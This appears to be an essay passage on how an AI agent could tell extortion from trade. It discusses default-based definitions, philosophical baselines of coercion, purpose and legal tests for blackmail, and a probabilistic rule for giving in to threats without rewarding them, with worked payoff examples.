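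So the requirement that the threatener lose by carrying out the threat is useful because it identifies the threats that a known policy of refusal can prevent. But Alice can evade this requirement, much as the Baron could by rewriting himself. She bets a friend $700 that Bob will soon be penniless, so that pressing the button nets her $200. To avoid paying her, an agent has to judge her threat against the default as it stood before she made the bet.

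### Three disputes about the default

Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in practice largely because people disagree about the default. His first example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. For the Americans, the default was a Cuba without missiles. Withdrawal would only have returned the Soviets to that default, so the demand was not extortion. For the Soviets, the default was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. By that standard, withdrawal was a loss and war was a much greater loss for both sides, so the Americans were extorting them. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Practically nothing either side threatened would then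 have counted as extortion, because hardly anything could be worse than nuclear war.

In his second example, a company wants to cut pay. Management threatens a lockout unless the workers accept 10% less, and the union threatens a strike unless pay stays where it is. The union argues that the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. In that case, management is extorting the workers, and the union is asking only for what they would have had anyway. Management replies that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means declining pay, so the union is the extortionist. Armstrong also asks whether an understanding between the two sides becomes the default for further negotiations. If it does, a side that gives way in one round starts the next from a worse position.

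In the third example, one person has water, another has food, and both will die if they don't trade. Suppose the water's owner demands nearly all the food. If the default is that both die, his refusal to trade would leave the food's owner no worse off than the default, so the demand is a very hard bargain. If the default is that they trade at least enough to keep each other alive, the demand is extortion, because the food's owner ends up worse off than the default whether he gives in or is left to die. Armstrong doubts that death can be the default when neither of them would ever let it happen. But both would die if each kept what he had, and most people would say that the default in an ordinary sale is that each side keeps what it has.

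Armstrong's conditions for extortion don't depend on whether the demand is fair. He notes that it is possible to extort fair treatment from somebody, and that many boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults. If the default is that customers keep buying from a business that discriminates, a boycott makes the owner worse off in order to force a concession. Under that default, an agent built to refuse everything that meets Armstrong's conditions would also refuse the boycotters.

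Negotiators often try to shift the default instead of defending their demands. One of Armstrong's imaginary envoys says that he is content himself but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives. Another says he will try to talk to his president, who is crazy and needs a concession. Both present the harm as something that will happen anyway and that they are helping to prevent, so a target who believes them sees an offer of help instead of a threat.

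### What people expect and what they are owed

Philosophers faced the same problem long before AI designers did. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* credits Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) with shaping almost all later analytic work on the subject. Roughly, he holds that one person coerces another by credibly announcing that he will attach a bad consequence to some action, so that the other refrains partly to avoid the consequence. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* classes this as an account focused on the person being coerced. Such accounts explain coercion by how that person's situation changes, so they typically need a baseline, the philosophers' term for a default.

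The encyclopedia applies a baseline by comparing it with the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less. A robber proposes to harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. Normally she could keep them and come to no harm, so this is a threat. A salesman proposes to give a customer no holiday unless she pays. Going without a free holiday is normal, so this is an offer. Armstrong makes the same comparison between the carried-out threat and the default.

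Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what people are obliged to do, and he gave a case in which the two differ. A slave owner who beats a slave regularly proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Most people would say that the owner coerces the slave.

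In one of Nozick's cases, the expected baseline takes precedence over the moral one. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 announces that the addict must now also perform a disagreeable task. If the supplier morally ought to supply nothing, this is an offer relative to the moral baseline but a threat relative to the expected one, and Nozick considers it a threat. His solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, under which he isn't beaten, and the addict prefers the expected one, under which he gets his dose on the usual terms.

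This does not settle Armstrong's pay dispute. Suppose people expect wages to fall but think the company ought to maintain them. The workers prefer the baseline with maintained wages, so the lockout is a threat against them, while management prefers the baseline with falling wages, so the strike is a threat against management. An agent acting for either side would then have grounds to refuse.

Michael Gorr argued in 1986 that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines agree. The encyclopedia objects that workers would prefer to be paid for nothing and customers would prefer free electricity. On Gorr's view, firing a shirker or cutting off a customer who doesn't pay would seem to be coercion, and an AI agent that used the recipient's preferred baseline would treat every invoice as a threat.

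Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard work in the field, uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually because it would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test works well where rights are clear, and Wertheimer drew on American court decisions about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

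Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tried to do without moral judgments. He cites Harry Frankfurt's objection that if the baseline is what the other party normally does, a seller makes a threat whenever he raises his price. Under Zimmerman's own test, an offer can be coercive only if the person making it is actively keeping the recipient out of a better starting position. In his example, a man kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a terrible job in his factory there. The owner of the island's only other factory finds the worker first and makes the same offer. Both exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, someone who corners the market in penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, but if he is the only seller because an accident destroyed everyone else's stock, he only exploits them by charging that price.

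Zimmerman also reports two cases that an editor raised as a challenge. In one, a thief steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it in exchange for a disagreeable favour. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it years earlier, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. The only notable difference is who has a right to the car. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether the rightful owner's offer was coercive, which is awkward for his attempt to define coercion without appealing to rights.

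Others dropped the baseline. Joan McGregor looked at unequal bargaining power, in which one party depends on the other, has no alternative, and faces serious harm that the other can influence. Both people in the food and water example fit that description, so one would have to know who can hold out longer. Mitchell Berman proposed that a coercive threat is wrong when carrying it out would be wrong. This separates Alice from Carol without a default, because destroying Bob's money is wrong and declining to sell him a machine is not. It works less well for blackmail in the everyday sense, since the Baron may be entitled to talk about his own affair.

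These philosophers mostly want to know whether someone has been wronged, or has an excuse for what he did. The designer of an AI agent needs to know when refusing will help. The slave owner wrongs the slave, but the slave gains nothing by refusing, because the owner would have beaten him that day anyway. An agent that used only the moral baseline would refuse in the slave's place and be beaten.

For this reason, one participant in Armstrong's thread wanted to define the default as what would happen if the other party didn't think that trade or extortion was possible. Norms then matter only where they affect what would happen. By default, Alice would leave Bob alone, Carol would keep her machine, and the slave owner would go on beating the slave. Armstrong liked the definition but thought it could be hard to evaluate honestly. A patient extortionist could also exploit it. If Alice steals $100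 from Bob every day for a month, he can expect the thefts to continue, and her proposal to stop for $1,000 looks like an excellent offer.

### Would the target regret the meeting?

Another participant in the thread suggested looking at the whole relationship instead of a single branch of the tree, and asking whether you would regret ever having met the other party. You wouldn't regret meeting a trader who sold you something you badly needed, but you would regret meeting someone who first put you into a bad situation and then sold you relief from it. An insurer may vividly describe how your house could burn down, but he doesn't create the danger, whereas a protection racket has to burn some houses or at least show that it can.

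Bob regrets meeting Alice, who costs him $1,000 or $10,000. He doesn't regret meeting Carol, even if he had hoped to pay $3,500, because without her there would be no machine to buy. The slave certainly regrets meeting the slave owner, so the test gives the answer most people want without any appeal to morality. Bob also regrets meeting the Alice who steals for a month before offering to stop. The worker on the island regrets meeting the kidnapper but not the second factory owner, which matches Zimmerman's view. In the stolen car case, the man who took the car had years of driving that he owed to the rightful owner, so he has no cause for regret when the owner takes it back.

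It also works well on Armstrong's example of a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. Perhaps they happened to be in a shot of other people, and he is charging a fee to suppress it. Perhaps he hangs around places where such couples meet. Or perhaps no photographer chooses those places deliberately, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs. In all three cases, the couple would rather not have met him, so they don't have to find out which one is true.

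Armstrong's three disputes are harder to judge by this test. The two people with food and water are both glad to have met, since each would have died alone. Under the test, any bargain between them is therefore trade, even one that leaves the weaker party barely alive. In the Cuban crisis, each superpower would probably have preferred a world without the other, so both count as extortionists, and the test doesn't settle whether the demand about Cuba was reasonable.

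In the pay dispute, the regret test has a worse fault, because past benefits can outweigh the harm of a present threat. After twenty years of decent wages, the workers may well be glad that they joined the company even if it now locks them out. Similarly, a supplier whose business has been worth $5,000 to Bob could extort $4,000 from him without making him regret that they met. An agent could apply the test to each episode separately, but then someone has to say when the episode began and what Bob would have had without it, which again means choosing a default. The regret test is itself a default test, in which the default is a world where the other party does not exist.

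The thread also pointed out that a protection racket is hard to distinguish from taxation. The Mafia provides some benefits along with its costs, and governments that run emergency services will lock you up if you don't pay the taxes that support them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that is hard to separate from extortion. An agent would face small versions of this problem every week. Suppose a city demands a $50 parking fine and will otherwise tow Bob's car at a cost to itself. If the default is that Bob parks for free, the city meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion, and an agent that refuses extortion will let it tow the car.

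### What an engineer would have to specify

To apply Armstrong's conditions, an agent needs to know what determines the default, the date from which to judge it, and how much each outcome is worth to both parties. Suppose Bob's agent rents data storage for $1,000 a year. At renewal, the supplier asks for $1,500 and says it will otherwise close the account, even though it would rather keep the customer. This is extortion if the default is another year at the old price, but a price rise if the default is what the contract provides after the year ends, which is no storage. The engineer could tell the agent to take the default from the contract wherever there is one, but would then need further rules for dealings without a contract.

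Law and custom would have to supply many of those rules, and the relevant facts are often missing from the conversation. Philosophers who favour a moral baseline compare two pharmacists who each ask $50 for an urgently needed medicine. One runs a private business, and $50 is a fair price. The other works for a public service that requires him to hand out the medicine free, and he wants a bribe. An agent could receive identical messages from both, so it would have to know the public service's rules to tell the fair offer from the demand for a bribe.

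The agent can usually estimate how much its principal would lose if the threat were carried out. Estimating how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out is harder, because the threatener has every reason to mislead the agent. The agent also needs a numerical threshold below which a threat is too trivial to matter, and nobody has a principled way of choosing one. Zimmerman, for example, admits that his intuitions are quite unclear about the proposal "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer."

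Some demands are extortion whichever default the agent uses. If the storage supplier threatens to publish Bob's files, publication would leave Bob worse off than either the old price or the expired contract, so the agent can treat the demand as extortion without choosing between those defaults. The agent could test each demand against several defensible defaults and refer it to its principal when the results differ. This would probably handle the clear cases well, but a threatener who knew about the procedure would make only demands for which the results differ.

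Armstrong argues that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations and behaviour once they know what it is. For example, if everyone knows that the storage contract lapses at the end of the year, Bob's agent can negotiate the renewal price in advance or keep a second supplier ready. If everyone knows that the old price carries over, the supplier will charge more in the first year. Both rules are workable, and either is better than arguing about extortion when the year ends.

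A participant in the thread, who preferred to talk about property rights, thought the choice mattered more than this. Negotiating is costly and sometimes impossible, so the initial rights should be close to what the parties would have agreed on anyway. He said it was clear in advance that talks over Cuba would end with no missiles there, so a right to station them was a bad starting point. Others replied that this had not been clear at all, especially given the missiles in Turkey, and that people rely on markets because they often can't predict what bargaining will produce.

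Armstrong's argument also works only if both parties know the default and use the same one. Suppose Bob's agent treats a sale at $3,500 as the default and refuses anything worse as extortion, while Carol treats no sale as the default and holds out for $4,700. They lose a sale worth $3,000 between them, even though each has a definite default and knows the other's. Even a shared default can be bad for one party. If the people with food and water both accept that the default is death, the one who can commit first may get almost everything the other has.

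## Judging a threat by its purpose: the Baron's sandal

Armstrong's decision tree needs a default, and people disagree about what it should be. A second family of definitions is based on the threatener's purpose. An act is extortion if it makes sense only because it will force the target to comply. Alice fits this definition because ruining Bob would not in itself benefit her. Carol seems not to, because a machine she fails to sell is still worth $2,000 to her.

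Armstrong tried out a definition of this kind in *Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail* (2013), a comic story on LessWrong. Under this definition, the Baron blackmails the Countess if he does something that is bad for him in itself, that makes sense only if it forces her to do something that benefits him, and that she would much prefer he couldn't do.

### From the letters to the sandal

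The story begins with a clear case. The Baron gives his love letters from the Countess to an acolyte, with orders to publish them unless she hands over a priceless vase. Publication would embarrass him too, so the plan pays only if she surrenders. All three parts of the definition hold, and most people would call this extortion. (It goes wrong anyway. A servant breaks the vase, the Countess has nothing to hand over, and the acolyte publishes as ordered.)

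The Countess then acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and rushes to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no interest in the sandal himself, and she would rather buy it from the shop. This case still meets the definition, which therefore also covers ticket touting.

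Next he remembers that he already owns the shop and has ordered its contents to go to charity. He cancels the donation. This meets the definition again, since he wants the sandal only to sell it to her, but he has merely decided not to give away his own property.

A puppy chews up the sandal, so the Baron pays the god Hephaestus to make another. While Hephaestus is making it, the Countess can't hire him. The case meets the definition only because of this delay, so whether a manufacturer counts as an extortionist would depend on how busy his supplier is. If Hephaestus could take the Countess's order as well, she would have no reason to mind the Baron's, and the third part of the definition would not be met.

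By now the sandal has cost the Baron 19.98 silver pieces. He resolves to accept no less than 20, and binds himself publicly by ordering the acolyte to kill his prize fighting kangaroo if he gets less. He knows that the Countess values the sandal at much more than that. He would profit at 19.99, so refusing that price makes sense only if it forces her to pay more, and she would prefer that he had not made the commitment. His commitment meets all three parts of the definition, but so does any shopkeeper's refusal to sell below a minimum price. Carol, who would profit at $3,500 but holds out for $4,700, fits the definition too.

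Suppose the sandal is worth 100 silver pieces to the Countess, and an AI agent does her shopping. If the agent refuses everything that fits the definition, it gives up a gain of 80 pieces because the seller held out for a hundredth of a piece more.

On his way to see the Countess, the Baron decides that his true costs were more like 200, so a price of 20 would no longer cover them. Armstrong notes that this changes nothing, because those costs are sunk. The Baron has no use for the sandal, so selling it for any amount is better for him than keeping it. Any minimum price above zero therefore fits the definition. The Baron also considers giving her the sandal but decides against it, and Armstrong asks whether that decision is blackmail too. No sale takes place, because the Countess has ruined her left sandal by washing it.

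The definition also covers the target's defences. The Countess would lose 90 units if she ever had to carry out a policy of refusal. The policy benefits her only because it forces the Baron to leave her alone, and he would prefer that she couldn't adopt it. Armstrong remarked elsewhere that threatening someone and committing to resist threats are very similar processes. An agent forbidden to extort, in this sense, could not haggle or protect itself.

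### Would he do it to a rock?

In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, Armstrong asked readers for borderline cases and gave one of his own. A builder agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1, green costs £150, and the buyer assumes nobody would use green at that price. The builder then commits to painting the car green, at a huge loss, unless the buyer pays another £10.

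One participant called this blackmail because the builder would have no motive to paint the car green if the buyer were a rock. Armstrong replied that defining a rock is much like defining the status quo. An automated rock, for example, might answer every such threat with an offer of £10. Another weakness of the test is that nobody would open a shop if all the customers were rocks.

Another participant offered a narrower test for sellers. Someone who withholds a chicken until he gets $5 is extorting only if he would rather give the chicken away than keep it, and withholds it just to get the money. Carol passes this test because she would rather keep her machine than give it away. The companies a reader mentioned in an earlier discussion, Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), fail it. The reader's examples were nineteenth-century railways that fitted uncomfortable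 benches in third class to push passengers into second, and software with built-in restrictions that customers can pay to remove. These companies make their product worse purely to influence what people pay. Many people resent this, but a third-class passenger is still better off than he would be without a train, and a purchasing agent that boycotted such sellers would find little software to buy.

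### The noisy neighbour and the photographer

A LessWrong commenter described two neighbours who play loud music. One says he loves it loud but will turn it down for $10. The other says he plays it so that people will pay him to stop, and also asks for $10. In both cases you can have noise, or silence and $10 less. The commenter considered the first a trade and the second extortion, because if no deal were possible, the first neighbour would keep playing and the second would have no reason to.

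That difference is what an agent needs to know. Suppose the noise costs you $30, and your neighbour knows in advance whether you pay.

| Your policy | He plays for pleasure | He plays to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$10 | −$10 |
| Never pay | −$30 | $0 |

If you can't tell which neighbour you have, refusing is better only if the chance that he plays to be paid is more than two in three. In general, that chance must exceed one minus the price divided by the harm. If Alice demands $1,000 from Bob to spare him a $10,000 loss, Bob would need to be more than 90% sure that her threat depends on his paying before refusing is better. Refusing therefore requires the most confidence about motive when the demand is small and the harm is large. Paying also attracts more threats, which this calculation leaves out, so the case for refusing is stronger than it suggests.

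The agent should ask whether the behaviour depends on payment. This is a somewhat better test than motive, because behaviour can depend on payment even when nobody intends it. In Armstrong's example, a photographer sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them. The couple face the same choice whether he caught them by accident or went looking for such couples. In another version, only photographers who happen to work near such couples stay in business. Nobody in this version has a bad motive, but if couples never paid, these photographers would lose their advantage, just as the deliberate one would go elsewhere. A pricing program that has learned by trial and error which customers pay to avoid trouble would be a similar case.

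### How to observe a motive, and how to hide one

An agent can look for this dependence by checking whether the neighbour played loud music before anyone had paid him, whether he plays when the people next door are away, and how he treats neighbours who never pay. Cost is another clue, since few people would spend £150 on paint for a £100 car without an ulterior motive. But one participant asked whether the builder might have green paint about to go bad and not want to spend £9 driving to the shop for black. A builder who wanted the extra £10 could easily claim this, and an agent with only his messages couldn't check.

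Threateners can also invoke a third party. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a message saying that someone else plans to hurt you, and that the sender can prevent it but needs money to do so. In another version, the Baron tells the Countess that a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for her letters, but that out of friendship she can have them for $50,000. If this is true, he would gain more by publishing, so a policy of refusal won't stop him. The participant who proposed the case still considered it blackmail in the ordinary sense, but he thought the Countess should commit to refusing only a Baron who would have to pay to publish. This distinction gives every threatener a reason to claim falsely that a tabloid has made an offer.

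A threatener can also sell the threat to someone with a real motive to carry it out, rather than fake a motive. A commenter on the sandal story gave an example from the television series *24*. A president's former wife has evidence that could ruin him, but she can't credibly threaten to use it, because doing so would ruin her first. She sells it to his election rival, who would gain by publishing it and can therefore demand that the president withdraw. Each deal benefits both parties, so neither would fail a test applied to one deal at a time. Another commenter argued that a president known never to give in would still be safe, because the rival would publish the evidence when he refused, which would send the former wife to prison. Knowing this, she wouldn't sell it.

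A threatener can also acquire a real motive, as Alice did by betting on Bob's ruin, and motives can be mixed. Armstrong imagined a man who wants to divert a river for his own reasons, knowing that this will open a cave and scatter the Countess's letters. He offers to leave the river alone if she pays him enough. One participant called this an ordinary division of the gains from a deal, but added that most people would feel it was extortion and that a small change in the numbers could make it so.

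### Nesov's doubt

Nesov asked whether the concept of blackmail belongs in decision theory. He argued that once a threat has arrived, the default is no longer possible, and the remaining payoffs look the same as those of a trade. By that measure, refraining from blowing up your car could be a charitable gift. He suggested that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind has solved a difficult problem by methods you can't see and concluded that you shouldn't cooperate. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" relies almost entirely on that intuition to identify blackmail.

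*Extortion and Pascal's wager*, a short post, recommends responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell, "assuming we ever manage to distinguish trade from extortion". Whether to respond therefore depends on the classification, but a god who sends believers to heaven and everyone else to hell fits either description.

Several replies to Nesov looked at the effect on other people's behaviour. One participant said he wanted the threatener to pick somebody else and the trader to pick him. Nesov objected that, once the threat had been made, not being threatened was no more available than free internet access from a made-up deity. The reply was that a known commitment to refuse could have prevented the threat, but no commitment could have made the deity exist.

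Nesov later guessed that you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation weren't happening and your best response is whatever makes it least likely to happen. Armstrong thought this was too broad because it also describes a threatener, who accepts a loss in one situation to make that situation less likely. Another participant concluded that refusing blackmail is often an effective policy against humans, but that blackmail as a category has no fundamental place in decision theory.

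Both sides are partly right. A designer chooses the agent's policy before any threat arrives, so the effect on future threateners is a real part of the problem, and detecting it doesn't require a feeling. But an agent that could calculate this effect would compare policies, as an updateless agent does, and wouldn't need the word "extortion". The word is useful for agents that can't do the calculation, but they need someone else to define it.

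### Where the law draws the line

Some laws already make a threat's legality depend on its purpose. On the media law blog Inforrm (2012), the American law professor Eugene Volokh describes a model provision that some jurisdictions have adopted almost word for word. Under it, a person who threatens to reveal a secret or make an accusation has a defence if he believed it to be true and only wanted the other party to behave in a way reasonably related to it, for instance by putting right a wrong. Saying "Give back my property or I'll call the police" is therefore not a crime.

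An agent could apply part of this rule without knowing the threatener's intentions, because the message often shows whether the demand is related to the threat. A threat to report Bob for breaking a fence is related to a demand that he pay for the repair, but not to a demand for his vote at a shareholders' meeting. The agent would still have to find out whether Bob broke the fence, and a threatener could invent a broken fence to make his demand look related.

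The legal rule leaves a puzzle, which Berman (2011) sets out in *Blackmail* using a "threat principle". Under this principle, it is normally permissible to threaten to do what it is permissible to do. There are two kinds of exception.

| | Doing it is permissible | Doing it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening it is permissible | Bargaining | Nuclear deterrence, perhaps |
| Threatening it is wrong | Blackmail | Extortion |

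In Berman's example, an acquaintance learns that a husband is unfaithful. The acquaintance may lawfully tell the wife or keep quiet, but he commits a crime if he asks the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet. Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, describe blackmail as two acts that are each legal alone but become a crime when combined. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* presents the problem as a conflict between the popular intuition that the demand is wrong and the reasoned conclusion that there is nothing wrong with selling information one may lawfully sell. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, denies that there is any paradox or contradiction. Drinking and driving are also each lawful alone and unlawful when combined, but we know why drunk driving is a crime, while scholars still disagree about why blackmail is.

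One well-known explanation is that blackmail wastes resources. The legal scholars Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman described a blackmailer who spends $200 on research to uncover a secret and then collects $300 for keeping it. He gains $100 and the target loses $300, so together they are $200 poorer, and the secret is as hidden as before. They argued that no sensible planner would tolerate an industry devoted to "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it". The economist Ronald Coase later endorsed the argument.

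An agent following this rule would refuse anyone who has spent resources only to improve his bargaining position. A participant in Armstrong's thread on trade negotiations proposed a similar rule. It classifies the Baron's actions in the sandal story better than Armstrong's definition does. Racing to the shop before the Countess is wasteful, having a new sandal made produces something she wants, and setting a lowest price of 20 uses no resources.

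Berman objects that the argument doesn't cover a blackmailer who learns the secret by accident, like the photographer who catches the couple in a picture of someone else. Ginsburg and Shechtman reply that he goes into the blackmail business when he demands payment, because publishing after a refusal would build his reputation for the next time. Berman answers that publishing usually takes almost no money or effort, and that the blackmailer might do it out of spite. He adds that a reputation for accepting losses is also extremely valuable in legitimate business, where it wins a larger share of the gains. The Baron wants such a reputation when he stakes his kangaroo. The rule will probably get weaker as threats take less effort to make, because a program that sends thousands of demands wastes almost nothing on each.

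Another explanation, from the legal scholar George Fletcher, is that the blackmailer keeps his power after the target has paid. A disclosure happens once, but the blackmailer can repeat his demand, so the target lives under his control. Fletcher argues that preventing such dominance is a central purpose of criminal law. Under the corresponding rule, the agent would ask whether payment ends the matter. Payment completes Bob's purchase of Carol's machine, but after the Countess pays for the Baron's silence, he still knows about the affair and can write again next month.

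This is easier to check than motive, and it gives the agent a practical reason to refuse, because a promise of silence is worth little if nobody can enforce it. But the legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh noted that making blackmail a crime strengthens the promise, since a blackmailer who has taken the money risks prosecution if he talks.

The rule also allows some extortion and rejects some honest trade. The car builder's threat is gone once he has painted the car black, so the rule would allow his demand for £10. Bob's storage supplier can raise the price every year, so the rule would reject an honest renewal. An agent could treat the chance of a repeated demand as a warning sign, but not as the test for extortion.

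## Giving in with a calculated probability

Armstrong's decision tree and the tests of purpose both require the agent to classify a demand before giving in or refusing. An agent can avoid much of this classifying by leaving part of its answer to chance. It gives in to an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander would have gained more, on average, by asking for something fair.

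The idea comes from Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, in which children on an imaginary planet learn it by dividing sweets. Mikhail Samin applied it to threats in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a LessWrong post that also exists as a paper. Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, wrote the post mainly to argue that smart AI systems will rarely threaten each other.

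### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts every offer will get $1 from anyone who knows this about him. One who rejects everything below $5 will get $5 from the same people, but he will get nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks it is fair to keep $6 and offer $4.

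Under the rule in *planecrash*, the responder accepts the $4 offer with some probability *p*. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so he expects 6*p*. An even split would have given him $5 for certain, so the unfair offer is worse for him if 6*p* is less than 5. The responder should therefore accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, or about 83%. The responder then gets about $3.33 on average from an offer that the strict responder would reject. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/9.

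In the novel, the probability of accepting an offer falls further below these fractions as the offers get worse, so a greedier proposer always does a little worse than a less greedy one. Yudkowsky stresses that the children aren't retaliating. A child whose offer fails knows that the other child was following the rule and may have had a different idea of what was fair.

A reader of Samin's post suggested a neater rule: accept with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer again does best by offering half. But this rule accepts $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, so it loses many more deals than necessary. Samin replied that the *planecrash* rule accepts as often as any rule can without rewarding unfair offers.

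Real people behave somewhat like this without calculating the probabilities. According to *Ultimatum Game*, an explainer on the experiments, people almost always accept $5 and are more likely to reject offers the further they fall below that, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4.

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, the head of a risk analytics team at a financial technology company describes using the rule on his employer. Before his annual review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with 90% probability after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. One reader warned that in most workplaces this would earn him a reputation for playing nasty games when he doesn't get his way.

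### From splitting money to extortion

The same calculation works for any demand. Let *A* be the other party's payoff if the agent agrees, *R* its payoff if the agent refuses, and *F* its payoff from the fair outcome. If the agent agrees with probability *p*, the other party expects *pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*. This is less than *F* when *p* is below (*F* − *R*)/(*A* − *R*).

Samin's next example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average, and Samin treats this as the fair outcome. Suppose one driver instead commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or 97.1%.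 Samin rounds this to 97%. The committed driver then gets 1.85 on average, less than he would get from the coin toss. The other driver gets −3.97 on average, compared with −100 if he never swerved.

*Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* connects this to extortion. An agent that can spend its own resources to harm another can create a game much like Chicken by threatening to do so.

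For extortion, the fair outcome is usually the default, in which the threatener gets nothing. Suppose the target pays with probability *p*, and the threatener gains *g* if paid and loses *c* if he carries out the threat. He expects *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*, so he loses on average if *p* is below *c*/(*g* + *c*). The Baron gains 10 if the Countess pays and loses 100 if he reveals the affair, so she can pay with a probability just below 100/110, or about 91%, and he still loses on average. This matches the earlier result that blackmail stops being worth it for him at a one-in-eleven chance of refusal.

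| Demand | Other party's result if the agent agrees | If it refuses | Fair outcome | Agree with a probability below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $4 out of $10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Swerve in Chicken | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Pay the Baron 10 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 90.9% |
| Pay Alice $1,000 | 1,000 | −500 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Buy Carol's machine at $4,700 | 2,700 | 0 | 1,500 | 55.6% |

Only the ratio of *g* to *c* matters for extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a high ratio of what the threatener can gain to what he can lose among the conditions that make extortion work well. Under the rule, the target pays less often when this ratio is high. If the Baron lost only 1 by revealing the affair, the Countess could pay at most about 9% of the time, and if he lost nothing, she could never pay.

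### What the rule saves

If the threatener can read the target perfectly, he makes no threat against a target who follows the rule, just as he makes none against one with a policy of refusal. The two differ when a threat comes anyway. These are the target's average losses once it has arrived, with the probability of paying set at its upper limit:

| Threat | Always pays | Follows the rule | Always refuses |
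|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, who loses 100 by revealing | 10 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Baron, who loses 1 by revealing | 10 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Baron, who loses nothing by revealing | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Alice, who loses $500 by pressing the button | $1,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |

Against the original Baron, the rule avoids most of the losses from always refusing. If he misjudges the Countess 5% of the time, she loses about 0.9 on average, compared with 5 if she always refuses and 9.5 if she always pays. If he misjudges her 20% of the time, she loses about 3.6, compared with 20 if she always refuses and 8 if she always pays. But if the blackmailer loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, the rule is hardly better than always refusing. Bob still expects to lose $7,000 when Alice threatens him, because she has little to lose compared with what she demands.

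The rule also reduces the damage from misclassifying a demand. Bob's agent doesn't have to decide whether Carol's price of $4,700 is extortion or hard bargaining. It buys at that price a little over half the time. If Carol knows this, she does better by asking $3,500, which splits the gain equally. If she sincerely thinks the fair price is slightly higher than $3,500, the sale will usually still go through. At $3,600, for example, she would gain $1,600, and the agent would buy with a probability just under 94%.

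### What the agent has to know

The agent needs to know the threatener's payoffs to use the formula. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about these payoffs to refuse. A target with partial information can give in with a probability low enough to be safe under any plausible estimate, so a cautious agent would assume the threatener's highest plausible gain and lowest plausible cost.

Threateners have good reason to lie about both. A threatener facing one of the purpose tests would claim that carrying out the threat benefits him, but against this rule he would do better to claim that it would hurt him badly. If the Baron would lose only 1 by revealing the affair but convinces the Countess that he would lose 100, she pays 90% of the time and he makes 8.9 on average. Shlomi, a LessWrong commenter who explains the rule with other numbers, notes that any method of bargaining towards efficient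 outcomes is vulnerable to lies about what the parties want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that there is no private information (facts that only one side knows) and that every commitment is fully credible, but its commentary says that neither assumption is trivial.

The formula also assumes that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. If he does so only some of the time, his expected loss is smaller, and the target must pay less often. A Baron who would lose 100 by revealing the affair, but carries out only one threat in ten, has an expected loss of 10. The Countess can safely pay at most 50% of the time, not 91%. If he is bluffing, she should never pay. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses a threatener who cannot bind himself at all. If he would lose anything by carrying out the threat,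 it cannot extract money from the target. A high probability of paying is therefore appropriate only against someone who has bound himself to carry out the threat.

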